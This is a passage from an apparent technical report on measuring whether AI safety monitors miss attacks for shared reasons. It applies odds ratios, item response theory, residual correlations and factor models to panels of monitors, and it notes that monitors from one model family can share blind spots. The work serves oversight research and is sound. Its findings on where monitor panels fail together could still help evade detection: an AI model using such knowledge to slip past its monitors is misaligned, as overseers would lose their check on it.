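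Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, applied the Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models to three contest problems. They compared programs from 14 language models with programs people had submitted before such models were common. Their measure is the average failure rate of single programs divided by the rate at which both programs in a pair fail. If single programs fail on one test in 10,000, this ratio would be 10,000 under independence. For one of the problems, the ratios at that failure rate were:

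| Pair | Improvement over a single program |
|---|---:|
| Two human programs | 168 |
| Two language-model programs | 3,345 |
| One of each | 6,342 |

All three kinds of pair therefore failed together more often than independence predicts, but the mixed pairs came closest to that prediction. In some other comparisons on the same problem, mixed pairs failed together less often than independence predicts, which requires a negative covariance. Human and model programs also tended to fail on different tests. On 3,725 of the problem's 5,000 tests, human programs failed about 43% of the time, while programs from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time.

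The largest ratios can be misleading. Almeida and colleagues reached low failure rates by removing the least reliable programs, and they warn that a single remaining fault can then dominate the result. A ratio can also be high when one program in a pair adds little reliability. Pairing human-written programs with programs written by smaller, openly available models gave a ratio of over 2.9 million in one comparison, but nearly all of the pair's reliability came from the human-written program.

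### Comparing attacks of similar difficulty

None of the three studies calculated how much of the dependence came from uneven difficulty. The simplest way to do so is to sort the attacks into groups of similar difficulty, compute the odds ratio within each group and combine the results. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, named after the statisticians Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel, does this with the formula

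$$\text{OR}_{MH} = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k / n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k / n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of attacks in group $k$, and $a_k$, $b_k$, $c_k$ and $d_k$ are that group's four cells in the usual order. For the two halves of the opening example, the numerator and the denominator are both 139.7:

$$\frac{1 \times 2{,}401}{2{,}500} + \frac{361 \times 961}{2{,}500} = \frac{49 \times 49}{2{,}500} + \frac{589 \times 589}{2{,}500} = 139.7$$

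The combined odds ratio is therefore 1, which correctly shows that the pooled value of 3.0 came entirely from uneven difficulty. The method still works when one group has an empty cell, as long as the overall denominator isn't zero. This makes it practical for good monitors, which may have no joint misses in some groups.

The tester should decide how to group the attacks before looking at the monitors' results. The groups could be based on the type of attack, or on difficulty ratings from people who haven't seen which monitors missed each attack.

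### Groups that are too broad

Grouping removes the effect of difficulty only if the attacks within each group are about equally hard. Suppose each monitor still misses 38% of the harder half, but that half consists of two equal sets of attacks, and each monitor misses 23% of one set and 53% of the other. Within each set, the monitors' misses are independent. The pooled odds ratio is now 4.2, and splitting the attacks into an easier and a harder half reduces it to 1.5. A tester might conclude that the monitors share a weakness, but splitting the harder half into its two sets would reduce the odds ratio to 1.

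Littlewood and colleagues show that for any two programs and any grouping of inputs, the joint failure rate has three parts. For the two monitors in this example, they are:

| Part of the joint miss rate | Size |
|---|---:|
| Independence baseline | 4.0% |
| Covariance between the groups' miss rates | 3.2% |
| Average covariance within groups | 1.1% |
| **Total** | **8.4%** |

The middle part comes from differences between the easier and harder halves. The last part could come from differences in difficulty within each half, a shared weakness, or both, and the counts from this grouping can't separate them. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their split between ordinary tests and edge cases, where difficulty may still vary within each category.

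Bishop and colleagues give a similar warning about nuclear reactor protection systems. Engineers sort the emergencies these systems must handle into types and assume that all emergencies of one type are equally likely to cause a failure. If that is wrong, their estimate of how often both safety channels fail may be too low. They avoid this error if at least one channel has the same failure rate throughout each type, and the same holds for monitors.

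Narrower groups reduce the remaining variation in difficulty but contain fewer misses each. If every group has only one attack, the Mantel–Haenszel formula gives zero divided by zero, because it multiplies pairs of cells and a single attack fills only one cell.

Grouping attacks can also hide a real shared weakness. Suppose the harder half consists of encoded attacks that A and B miss more often because their developers used the same training data, while most other monitors catch them easily. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is still 1, because it compares A and B only within each half, and their shared weakness appears only as a difference between the halves.

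### Scoring difficulty from the monitors' own misses

A tester without a ready-made label might measure difficulty by counting how many monitors missed each attack. This fails completely if the count includes only A and B. In the running example, the groups would be:

| Monitors that missed the attack | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Both catch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 840 |
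| One | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Both | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No group contains both joint misses and joint catches, so $a_k d_k$ is zero in every group and the combined odds ratio is 0. The same happens with any two monitors that each miss at least one attack the other catches. This result comes entirely from how the tester formed the groups, even though it looks like perfect complementarity.

A larger panel reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Suppose ten monitors are equally accurate and independent on each attack. Among attacks that exactly five of them miss, a miss by A leaves only four misses for the other nine monitors, so B is less likely to miss. The true odds ratio for A and B is 1, but it comes out as 0.64 in that group and 0.44 among attacks that exactly two monitors miss.

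The tester can avoid this by counting only the other eight monitors' misses on each attack, not A's or B's. In the opening example, with eight more monitors of the same kind, this lowers the odds ratio from 3.0 to 1.2. With only one other monitor, it falls to 2.4. The odds ratio stays above 1 because the count is a noisy measure of difficulty, so some hard attacks are grouped with easy ones. Item response theory instead treats each attack's difficulty as unknown and estimates it from the whole panel's record.

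## How can a latent difficulty model separate hard attacks from shared model weakness?

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where it uses two hidden quantities, a student's ability and a question's difficulty, to predict whether the student will answer correctly. Researchers now use it on AI benchmarks too. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted IRT models to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks to pick the most informative questions for evaluating a new model.

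To apply IRT to monitors, we can treat each attack as a student and each monitor as a question on the exam. A hard attack gets past most monitors, much as an able student answers most questions. The one-parameter model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives attack $i$ a difficulty $\delta_i$ and monitor $j$ a strength $s_j$. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the monitor misses the attack, then

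$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \delta_i - s_j$$

A monitor with a strength of 2.2 misses 10% of attacks with difficulty 0 and half of those with difficulty 2.2. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies every monitor's odds of a miss by 2.7.

The two-parameter model also gives each monitor a sensitivity $a_j$, which sets how sharply its miss rate rises with difficulty:

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = a_j(\delta_i - s_j)$$

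If the sensitivity is 2 instead of 1, a monitor with a strength of 2.2 misses only 1.2% of attacks of difficulty 0, but it still misses half of those of difficulty 2.2. A list of forbidden text patterns might have a low sensitivity, because whether an attack contains one of the patterns may have little to do with how often other monitors miss it.

A third parameter would give each monitor a minimum miss rate, even on the easiest attacks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted all three versions to language models' answers in several languages. On English maths problems, the average negative log-likelihood per answer (lower is better) was 0.420 with one parameter, 0.383 with two and 0.381 with three. Two parameters therefore seem a sensible starting point, although the data were answers to exam questions, not monitors' catch-or-miss records.

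### Local independence

All of these models assume local independence, which means that once we know an attack's difficulty, knowing one monitor's result doesn't help predict another's. For attacks of a given difficulty, the joint miss rate is then the product of the monitors' miss rates. Eckhardt and Lee likewise assumed that separately written programs fail independently on any given input.

Under local independence, monitors' misses are independent among attacks of the same difficulty. Two monitors share a weakness if they both miss such attacks more often than independence predicts. Suppose monitors A and B each miss half the attacks of a certain difficulty. If only difficulty linked their misses, they would both miss 25% of those attacks. If they both miss 35%, they have something in common that the other monitors lack.

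*Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) describes two ways local independence fails in questionnaires. Sometimes one answer determines another, since a person who can walk several miles can also walk one. The equivalent for monitors would be two judges built from the same language model with slightly different prompts. In other cases, a group of questions measures something the rest of the questionnaire doesn't, just as two judges might both be poor at reading Welsh. A developer could drop one of two near-copies with little loss, but two judges that are both poor at Welsh may still catch different attacks in English.

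### Why difficulty should be a random effect

With enough monitors, a tester could estimate each attack's difficulty separately. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* is a complete public record of 71 language models on 13,868 exam questions. The share of models that answered correctly ranges from 10% to 99% across its sample questions, and 71 results per question are enough to place most questions on a difficulty scale. A panel of four monitors gives only four catch-or-miss results per attack. The estimated difficulty would be minus infinity for an attack that all four catch and plus infinity for one that all four miss.

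When every attack's difficulty is estimated separately, adding attacks doesn't correct the estimates of the monitors' strengths, because each new attack adds another unknown difficulty. Errors in the estimated difficulties distort the estimates for the monitors. In a Rasch model with two monitors, the estimated difference between their strengths is twice the true difference, however many attacks the tester collects.

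The standard solution is to treat difficulty as a random effect. The tester assumes that difficulties follow some distribution $g(\delta)$, usually a standard normal one, and averages over it. If $y_j$ is 1 for a miss by monitor $j$ and 0 for a catch, the probability of a whole pattern of results is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_J) = \int g(\delta)\,\prod_{j=1}^{J} P_j(\delta)^{y_j}\,\bigl[1-P_j(\delta)\bigr]^{1-y_j}\,d\delta$$

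The model now has only two unknowns per monitor, no matter how many attacks there are, and more attacks make the estimates more precise. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* to test local independence in a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts. They had 48 responses per prompt and replaced the integral with a sum over 61 possible quality levels. They also estimated the shape of the distribution instead of assuming it was normal.

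Giving up on individual difficulties matters little here, because the aim is to learn about monitors. The tester can still calculate a rough difficulty for any attack afterwards, relative to the monitors in the panel.

### The probit model as a factor analysis

If we replace the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$, the two-parameter model becomes a special case of the threshold model behind the tetrachoric correlation. Suppose each monitor's hidden score is a weighted sum of the attack's difficulty and independent noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$, all with a standard deviation of 1:

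$$X_{ij} = \lambda_j\,\delta_i + \sqrt{1-\lambda_j^2}\;\varepsilon_{ij}$$

With a cut-off of $h_j$, the monitor misses an attack of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

$$P_j(\delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda_j\,\delta - h_j}{\sqrt{1-\lambda_j^2}}\right)$$

This is a two-parameter model with sensitivity $\lambda_j/\sqrt{1-\lambda_j^2}$ and strength $h_j/\lambda_j$. Two monitors' scores have only difficulty in common, so the correlation between them is simply the product of their weights:

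$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j\,\lambda_k$$

The tetrachoric correlation estimates $r_{jk}$, so fitting the two-parameter probit model amounts to testing whether a single common factor, difficulty, can explain the whole table of tetrachoric correlations. Factor analysts call the weights $\lambda_j$ loadings.

A tester can fit the model either to the correlations or to the full patterns of catches and misses. Factor analysis of the correlations is quick, but it uses only pairs of monitors and has the same trouble with empty cells as the tetrachoric correlation. Fitting the full patterns also uses the attacks that three or more monitors missed, and doesn't need a separate correction for each empty cell.

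### How many monitors does the test need?

The model is useful only if the data could contradict it. With $J$ monitors there are $2^J$ possible patterns of catches and misses, whose proportions add up to 100%. The one-factor model has a cut-off and a loading for each monitor:

| Monitors | Free proportions | Parameters | Left over for testing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | none |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
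| 4 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 | 10 | 21 |

Records from only two monitors can't separate hard attacks from shared weakness. The running example's correlation of 0.61 fits equally well whether both monitors have a loading of 0.78 on attack difficulty and share no weakness, or both have a loading of 0.5 and a shared weakness accounts for the rest of the correlation.

With three monitors, the three correlations determine the three loadings. For monitor A,

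$$\lambda_A^2 = \frac{r_{AB}\,r_{AC}}{r_{BC}}$$

The one-factor model can therefore match any three positive correlations unless this formula gives a value above 1. It gives 2.6 for the three monitors discussed earlier whose tetrachoric correlations were 0.83, 0.83 and 0.26. When the value is 1 or less, the only remaining check is the share of attacks that all three monitors miss, and a mismatch there could also mean that difficulty isn't normally distributed.

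Four monitors have six correlations and only four loadings. If difficulty is the only thing they share, then

$$r_{AB}\,r_{CD} = r_{AC}\,r_{BD} = r_{AD}\,r_{BC}$$

because each product equals $\lambda_A\lambda_B\lambda_C\lambda_D$. A tester can check this with a pocket calculator, though sampling error will keep the three products from matching exactly.

### Four monitors from two families

Suppose a tester runs four monitors on 10,000 attacks. Monitors A1 and A2 use language models from one family, while B1 and B2 use models from another. Each monitor misses 10% of the attacks. Two monitors from the same family jointly miss 427 attacks (about 43 per 1,000), and two from different families jointly miss 267 (about 27 per 1,000):

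| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---:|---:|
| Joint misses | 427 | 267 |
| Expected if independent | 100 | 100 |
| Phi | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Odds ratio | 11 | 4.1 |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.65 | 0.40 |

All six pairs of monitors share far more misses than they would by chance, so the monitors aren't independent. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because it would make the product of the two correlations the same however the four monitors are split into two pairs. The product is 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 when the monitors are paired by family, but 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 for each of the other two splits.

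If the tester fits a single factor to the correlations anyway, the least-squares fit gives every pair a correlation of 0.48. That predicts 314 joint misses per pair, which is too few within families and too many across them. The true cross-family correlation is only 0.40, so the fit also overstates the effect of difficulty. This happens because the single factor absorbs part of what monitors in the same family share.

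### Residual correlations

A more general way to find such pairs is to correlate the residuals of each pair of monitors across attacks. A monitor's residual on an attack is its result (1 for a miss, 0 for a catch) minus the miss probability that the model predicts. Wendy Yen proposed this statistic, known as $Q_3$, in 1984 for exams, where it correlates the residuals of two questions across students.

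It is natural to expect a $Q_3$ of zero when there is no extra dependence, but the expected value is about

$$-\frac{1}{J-1}$$

for $J$ monitors. This is because the tester estimates each attack's difficulty from the same results that go into the residuals. Suppose only A1 misses an attack. In a Rasch model with four equally strong monitors, the best estimate of the miss probability is one in four, so A1's residual is 0.75 and the others' are −0.25. The residuals for every attack add up to zero in this way. If one of them is above zero, the others must on average be below it, and for $J$ equally variable quantities that always add up to zero, the average correlation is exactly $-1/(J-1)$. That is −0.33 for four monitors, −0.11 for ten and −0.05 for twenty.

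In the example with two families, the Rasch residuals give these values:

| | $Q_3$ | Difference from −0.33 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same family | −0.12 | +0.21 |
| Different families | −0.44 | −0.10 |

Every value is negative, even for the monitors that share a weakness, so a tester who looked only for positive residual correlations would miss that weakness. The last column adds $1/(J-1)$ to each correlation, a suggestion by Yen that the manual for the Rasch software Winsteps mentions in *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*. Since the residuals have to balance, high values for some pairs force low values for others, so the −0.10 in that column doesn't mean that monitors from different families compensate for each other.

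Christensen and colleagues found that researchers used cut-offs for $Q_3$ from 0.1 to 0.7, most often 0.2, with little justification. They simulated data without extra dependence in 204 set-ups, 10,000 times each, and recorded the largest residual correlation. This maximum tended to be higher with more questions and lower with more respondents, so no single cut-off works everywhere. Comparing each value with the average across all pairs, as the psychometrician Ida Marais proposed, made the results more stable. They also cite Marais's warning that residual correlations are hard to interpret with fewer than 20 questions, and few panels have that many monitors.

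They recommend a parametric bootstrap. The tester fits the model, uses it to generate many artificial data sets in which local independence holds, and analyzes each one exactly as the real data were analyzed. A real pair is suspicious if its $Q_3$ is higher than nearly all the artificial values. This avoids relying on the formula, which is only approximate and doesn't suit every way of estimating difficulty.

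Yazdani and colleagues tested pairs of grading criteria, estimating a response's quality for each pair from the other criteria only. This removes the negative bias but creates a positive one, because any error in the estimated quality affects both residuals in the same direction. Their average $Q_3$ was 0.045, which looks like mild extra dependence, but the average was 0.061 in artificial data with no extra dependence.

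The method picked out the pairs that one would expect to be redundant. Among criteria with similar wording, 18.5% of pairs had a residual correlation above the bootstrap threshold, compared with 11.2% in the artificial data. Among criteria with very different wording, the figure was 3.7% in both the real and artificial data. A tester could compare pairs of monitors that share a base model or training data with pairs that don't.

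*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports $Q_3$ for pairs of benchmark questions, correlated across language models. The average is close to zero on several benchmarks, and on two of them only about 1% of pairs are above 0.20 (after adjustment). This suggests that few questions are near-duplicates. Like most published $Q_3$ values for language models, these values don't measure whether two models fail on the same questions.

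### A factor for each family

If a tester already suspects that families matter, the model can include them directly. Each monitor's hidden score gets an extra term for its family $g$:

$$X_{ij} = \lambda_j\,\delta_i + \gamma_j\,f_{ig} + \text{noise}$$

Here $f_{ig}$ is how well attack $i$ exploits the weakness of family $g$, and $\gamma_j$ is how much that weakness affects monitor $j$. The family factors are independent of difficulty and of each other. Psychologists call this a bifactor model. A testlet model is a simpler version in which $\gamma_j/\lambda_j$ is the same for every member of a family. Its name comes from exams in which several questions refer to the same passage, so a student who misreads the passage gets several wrong.

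In the example, monitors from different families share only difficulty, while those from the same family share difficulty and a family factor. If all four monitors are equally sensitive to difficulty, the correlations split neatly:

| Part of each monitor's hidden score | Share of variance |
|---|---:|
| Attack difficulty | 0.40 |
| Family weakness | 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25 |
| Specific to the monitor | 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 |

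These shares add up for correlations but not for joint misses, where each factor's share depends on which factor is added first. By chance alone, A1 and A2 would have 100 joint misses. Adding difficulty raises this to 267, and then adding the family factor raises it to 427, so difficulty accounts for 167 extra misses and the family factor for 160. If we add the family factor first, it accounts for only 93 and difficulty for 234. A developer who reports the percentage of joint misses that comes from a shared weakness should therefore also state the order. It is clearer to say that without the shared weakness, A1 and A2 would have had 267 joint misses instead of 427.

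The split also depends on the assumption that the two families are equally sensitive to difficulty. With only two families, no amount of data can test this. Each of the following combinations reproduces all six correlations, and therefore every pattern of catches and misses:

| | Family A: difficulty | Family A: weakness | Family B: difficulty | Family B: weakness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal sensitivity | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
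| A more sensitive | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| A has no shared weakness | 0.65 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The data show that at least one family has a shared weakness, but not which one. Adding one monitor from a third family, C, would make it possible to tell, as long as that monitor shares nothing except difficulty with the others. The formula for three monitors then gives A1's loading on difficulty from the correlations among A1, B1 and C. A tester who can use only five monitors therefore learns more from an unrelated fifth one than from a third member of family A.

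The four monitors have only six pairwise correlations, so giving every pair its own extra dependence term, instead of deciding on families in advance, would leave none for estimating difficulty. *The Expected Parameter Change (EPC) for Local Dependence Assessment* (2018) discusses this problem in latent class models, which sort cases into a few hidden groups instead of placing them on a continuous scale. Even when the data in theory determine the extra terms, the estimates can be very unstable, and the main hidden variable becomes hard to separate from the dependence between particular pairs. It therefore makes sense to add terms only for pairs with a specific reason to fail together or with clearly high residual correlations.

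Hofmann and colleagues tried models with several hidden dimensions and got worse results than with one. But they were looking for the best way to score and rank language models, and a second dimension can be real without improving a ranking.

Once the model is fitted, a developer can learn the most from the attacks that A1 and A2 both miss and B1 and B2 both catch. Difficulty alone seldom produces that pattern, so reading these attacks is the quickest way to find out what weakness A1 and A2 share.

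### A map of 1,348 language models

Family factors find only the groups that the tester thought to include. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a method that needs no groups. The method, Jeon and colleagues' latent space item response model (2021), extends the Rasch model with a map. Luo and colleagues used it to place every language model and every question on a two-dimensional map. If language model $m$ is at point $z_m$ and question $i$ is at $w_i$, the probability $p_{mi}$ of a correct answer follows

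$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i\rVert$$

where $\theta_m$ is the language model's overall performance and $\beta_i$ is how easy the question is. The last term is the distance between the two points, and a greater distance means a lower chance of success. Two language models at nearly the same point are far from the same questions, so they tend to fail together more than their accuracy and the questions' difficulty would predict.

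Luo and colleagues fitted the map to 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Within a task, questions with the same correct answer often ended up close together. The navigation questions, for example, formed two clusters, with the 145 "No" questions in one and the 105 "Yes" questions in the other. In a task about working out who is lying, one language model got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong, and another did the opposite. Much of the apparent difference in reasoning therefore came from which answer each language model favoured.

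The same habit would show up differently in a test of monitors. The right response to an attack is always to flag it, so a judge that tends to answer "harmless" has a higher miss rate, which the model counts as lower strength. However, a judge's answer format could still create a shared weakness. In a further experiment with 17 smaller language models, the clusters became more pronounced when the researchers scored the letter of each option instead of its text, although the prompts were the same. Before blaming shared training data for two judges' joint misses, a tester could check whether the overlap persists when one of them answers in a different format.

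The study also shows that similar accuracy is a poor guide to how much two models' errors overlap. A model from Microsoft's Phi-3 series answered 3,253 questions correctly, and one from DeepSeek answered 3,239. Exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 questions. These figures imply 1,436 shared errors, compared with about 1,098 expected by chance, and a phi coefficient of only 0.24.

Adding a term to a latent difficulty model can greatly change its estimates of overall performance. Luo and colleagues added a term for how well each language model did on questions grouped by their correct answer. When they left that term out of the final score, Phi-3 fell from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. A monitor's estimated strength could shift similarly when a tester adds a family factor, so strength estimates from difficulty models with different terms aren't comparable.

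With this many coordinates, a map might only be fitting noise. To check, the researchers took 100 of the language models, hid a tenth of their results, and predicted the hidden results using two statistical models. One had separate effects for each task and correct answer, and the other also had the map. The map reduced the average prediction error (log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332, and it helped in all ten repetitions. Better predictions of hidden results are stronger evidence of real structure than a close fit to the results the model has already seen. A tester can apply the same check to family factors.

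The map is better suited to large collections of language models than to a typical panel of monitors. With four monitors, it would have to estimate each attack's two coordinates and difficulty from four catch-or-miss results.

### Coupling the verdicts directly

Other researchers model dependence between judges because they want to combine the judges' votes, usually on items whose correct label they don't know. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, used a model that physicists developed for magnets. It has no hidden variable apart from the unknown label. For attacks alone, where the label is known, the probability of a pattern of misses is proportional to

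$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_j b_j\,y_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}\,y_j\,y_k\Bigr)$$

$b_j$ reflects how readily monitor $j$ misses attacks. $W_{jk}$ is the coupling between monitors $j$ and $k$, which is the natural logarithm of their odds ratio when the results of all the other monitors stay the same. With only two monitors, the coupling is the ordinary log odds ratio, which is 2.23 in the running example.

They tested the approach with six language models as judges. The table gives the percentage of labels that each method inferred correctly:

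| Task | Weighted majority vote | Same couplings for both labels | Separate couplings for each label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevance of a text to a question | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Toxicity of a comment | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Accuracy of a summary | 61 | 64 | 68 |

The weighted vote assumes that judges are independent once the true label is known, so the gains suggest they weren't. Separate couplings did best on every task, which is another reason not to pool misses with false alarms.

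An Ising model describes well which monitors fail together, but it can't explain why. Hard attacks produce positive couplings between all the monitors, and a shared weakness produces a larger coupling between some of them. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a weak common factor gives almost the same probabilities as an Ising model in which each coupling is the product of two loadings. So separating difficulty from shared weakness takes the same analysis with couplings as with tetrachoric correlations. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest assuming independence first, adding a common factor if all the judges seem to be correlated, and using couplings if particular pairs agree strongly.

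*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas. It assumes that judges' scores depend on the true quality of an answer and on confounders, which are other features, such as length, that influence several judges at once. The method splits the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix into one part containing direct links between a few pairs of judges and another containing a small number of factors that affect many judges.

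With 11 to 20 judges, CARE had the lowest error on all six rating tasks and the highest accuracy on five of six classification and preference tasks. The size of the improvement depends on the baseline and the version of CARE. On one rating task, CARE's error was 26.8% lower than a majority vote's but only 9% lower than a simple average's. On a task about which of two answers people preferred, one version of CARE was right 70% of the time and the other 54%, compared with 63% for a simple average.

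Someone using CARE still has to decide which of the factors is quality. Zhao and colleagues normally choose the one that accounts for most of the shared variation, and suggest using a small set of human ratings if that choice seems doubtful. Someone testing monitors similarly has to decide which factor is difficulty. In a set that contains only attacks, it is probably the strongest factor, but that is an assumption about the panel that the mathematics doesn't guarantee. People could rate how well disguised a sample of the attacks is, without seeing the monitors' results, and the factor that best matches their ratings would be the best candidate for difficulty.

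Zhao and colleagues looked for features of the text that correlated with the remaining factors. In ratings of peer reviews, one factor correlated with review length at 0.49. The researchers don't claim that length caused the judges' errors, but a developer can test for this kind of cause. If a family factor is strongest on long attacks, the developer can shorten some of them without changing their content and see whether both monitors start to catch them.

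## When does that separation fail?

A latent difficulty model infers how hard an attack is only from the panel's own misses, so it counts a weakness that every monitor in the panel shares as difficulty. Jo, Garg and Raghavan examined this problem in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), using language models' exam answers. They argue that any claim of monoculture, meaning that models agree more than they should, depends on two choices by the analyst. One is the null model, which defines how much joint failure to expect from models with no special connection. The other is which models and questions to include.

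### Adding difficulty to the null model

Their first experiment used 72 models' answers to 14,042 questions from MMLU, a collection of exams in 57 subjects. It also used 451 models' answers to 11,994 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They compared four null models. Two were the chance baselines of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues, which treat all questions as equally hard. The third was an IRT model that gave every question the same difficulty, and the fourth let difficulty vary.

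With the first three, many pairs of models had strongly correlated errors. Once difficulty could vary, the correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Jo and colleagues show the correlations as coloured grids, so readers can judge the drop only by eye.

The fourth null model treats each answer option as a separate item, which makes 56,168 items for MMLU, and estimates each item's difficulty and sensitivity from only 72 results. Some of the drop may therefore come from overfitting. But the results changed little when the researchers treated each question as a single right-or-wrong item, which is closer to a catch-or-miss record.

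The second experiment gives a reason to doubt that the models were nearly independent and that earlier studies mistook hard questions for shared errors.

### When all the monitors are alike

Jo and colleagues fitted the same IRT model with varying difficulty to different sets of AI models. When they started with only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data, the residual correlations looked like noise. The correlations among the OpenAI models appeared as they added models from other companies.

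The researchers repeated the test with their own classifiers, which they had trained to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. When the researchers fitted the model to the forests alone, they again found almost no residual correlation. The model's difficulty estimates for many cases were very low or very high, because the forests nearly all succeeded or failed together. The correlation appeared as the researchers added 2 logistic regressions, 15 small neural networks and finally 25 artificial classifiers that were right or wrong at random.

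The same thing would happen to the four monitors from two families if the tester replaced B1 and B2 with two more monitors from family A. Every pair would then have a tetrachoric correlation of 0.65 and 427 joint misses in 10,000 attacks. The three products of correlations would all be 0.42, and $Q_3$ would be −0.33 for every pair. Both results are what the tester would expect if the monitors shared only difficulty, yet 0.25 of the 0.65 would still come from the family's weakness.

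The algebra explains why the fit is perfect. If every monitor has the same loading $\lambda$ on difficulty and $\gamma$ on the weakness, its hidden score is

$$X_{ij} = \lambda\,\delta_i + \gamma\,f_i + \text{noise} = \sqrt{\lambda^2+\gamma^2}\;\delta_i^* + \text{noise}, \qquad \delta_i^* = \frac{\lambda\,\delta_i + \gamma\,f_i}{\sqrt{\lambda^2+\gamma^2}}$$

The combined quantity $\delta^*$ is normally distributed, so a model with a single difficulty factor reproduces every pattern of catches and misses. Adding more attacks or more monitors from family A wouldn't help separate the weakness from difficulty. If the monitors differed in how much the weakness affected them relative to difficulty, a large enough panel would reveal a second factor. Even then, the tester couldn't tell from the record which mixture of the two factors was difficulty.

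How much of the overlap counts as excess therefore depends on the panel. The table compares the 427 joint misses of A1 and A2 with the predictions of four null models:

| What the null model allows for | Predicted joint misses | Excess |
|---|---:|---:|
| Miss rates only | 100 | 327 |
| Difficulty, fitted to one monitor from each of several families | 267 | 160 |
| Difficulty, fitted to A1, A2, B1 and B2 | 314 | 113 |
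| Difficulty, fitted to monitors from family A only | 427 | 0 |

Including a few monitors from a second family isn't enough to prevent this failure. With eight monitors from family A and two from family B, a least-squares fit predicts a correlation of 0.64 between A1 and A2, which leaves an excess of only about 5.

### Every record fits some null model

Jo and colleagues also prove more generally that any record of catches and misses, however dependent the misses are, is consistent with monitors that miss attacks independently once some latent variable is fixed. In the proof, the latent variable is the attack's full pattern of catches and misses. Given that pattern, every monitor's result is certain, so the results are independent. Averaging over the patterns in their observed proportions gives back the original record.

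For the running example, this means four types of attack:

| Type of attack | Share of attacks | A's chance of a miss | B's chance of a miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 6% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 84% | 0% | 0% |

The monitors are independent within each type, and together the types reproduce the 2×2 table exactly. For a panel of $m$ monitors, $2^m$ types are always enough.

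Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, had already proved this for any set of two-valued variables. They warned that a latent variable built this way is too artificial to be of much scientific interest, which is fair, since "attacks that A misses and B catches" only restates the record. In their more natural example, two normal variables with a positive correlation $r$ become independent given a third normal variable that has a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with each of them. The hidden correlation in the running example is 0.61, so difficulty alone can account for the whole correlation with a loading of $\sqrt{0.61} \approx 0.78$.

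Many intermediate models lie between one dimension of difficulty and a separate type for every pattern. Jo and colleagues fitted IRT models with up to 64 dimensions to both sets of exam answers, and the residual correlations shrank towards zero as the number of dimensions grew. This is unsurprising for the MMLU data, where 64 dimensions is almost one per model. A richer model that includes the simpler one can always fit at least as well, so a better fit doesn't prove that the extra dimensions represent difficulty. A tester can find a shared weakness only by ruling out some kinds of difficulty in advance, and can't tell from catch-or-miss records which kinds to rule out.

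### Clusters that follow who built the models

The researchers then fitted a model with two dimensions of ability to each dataset, plotted the language models on a map, and looked for outside information that could help interpret the results. On MMLU-Pro, the language models formed two clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy. The clusters matched the language models' provenance, meaning who had contributed them, which family they belonged to and how they had been developed. An analysis of accuracy by question type didn't support another possible explanation, that some language models were better at mathematics and others at reading.

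Jo and colleagues concluded that the null model shouldn't include the second dimension, because that dimension would explain away the dependence they were looking for. They therefore accept that the MMLU-Pro models share some errors beyond what difficulty explains. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence that the clusters match provenance comes from plots, and models with a common origin might also share a real skill that the question types don't capture.

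On the original MMLU data, the language models fell roughly along a single line that tracked their accuracy, so one dimension of ability describes these data well. Jo and colleagues decline to call the models independent, because a set of similar models would produce the same pattern. They suggest that this set lacks variety because it contains only closed models, which is doubtful because they say elsewhere in the paper that it includes open-weight models. Their caution still makes sense, because 72 models from many companies can still share much of their training data.

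A developer usually knows more about the origins of its monitors than Jo and colleagues knew about public leaderboard entries. It can record each monitor's base model, training data and prompt before the test, then check whether residual correlations are higher between monitors that have any of these in common. This can reveal weaknesses that some monitors share, but not one that affects the whole panel.

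### The same problem in medical testing

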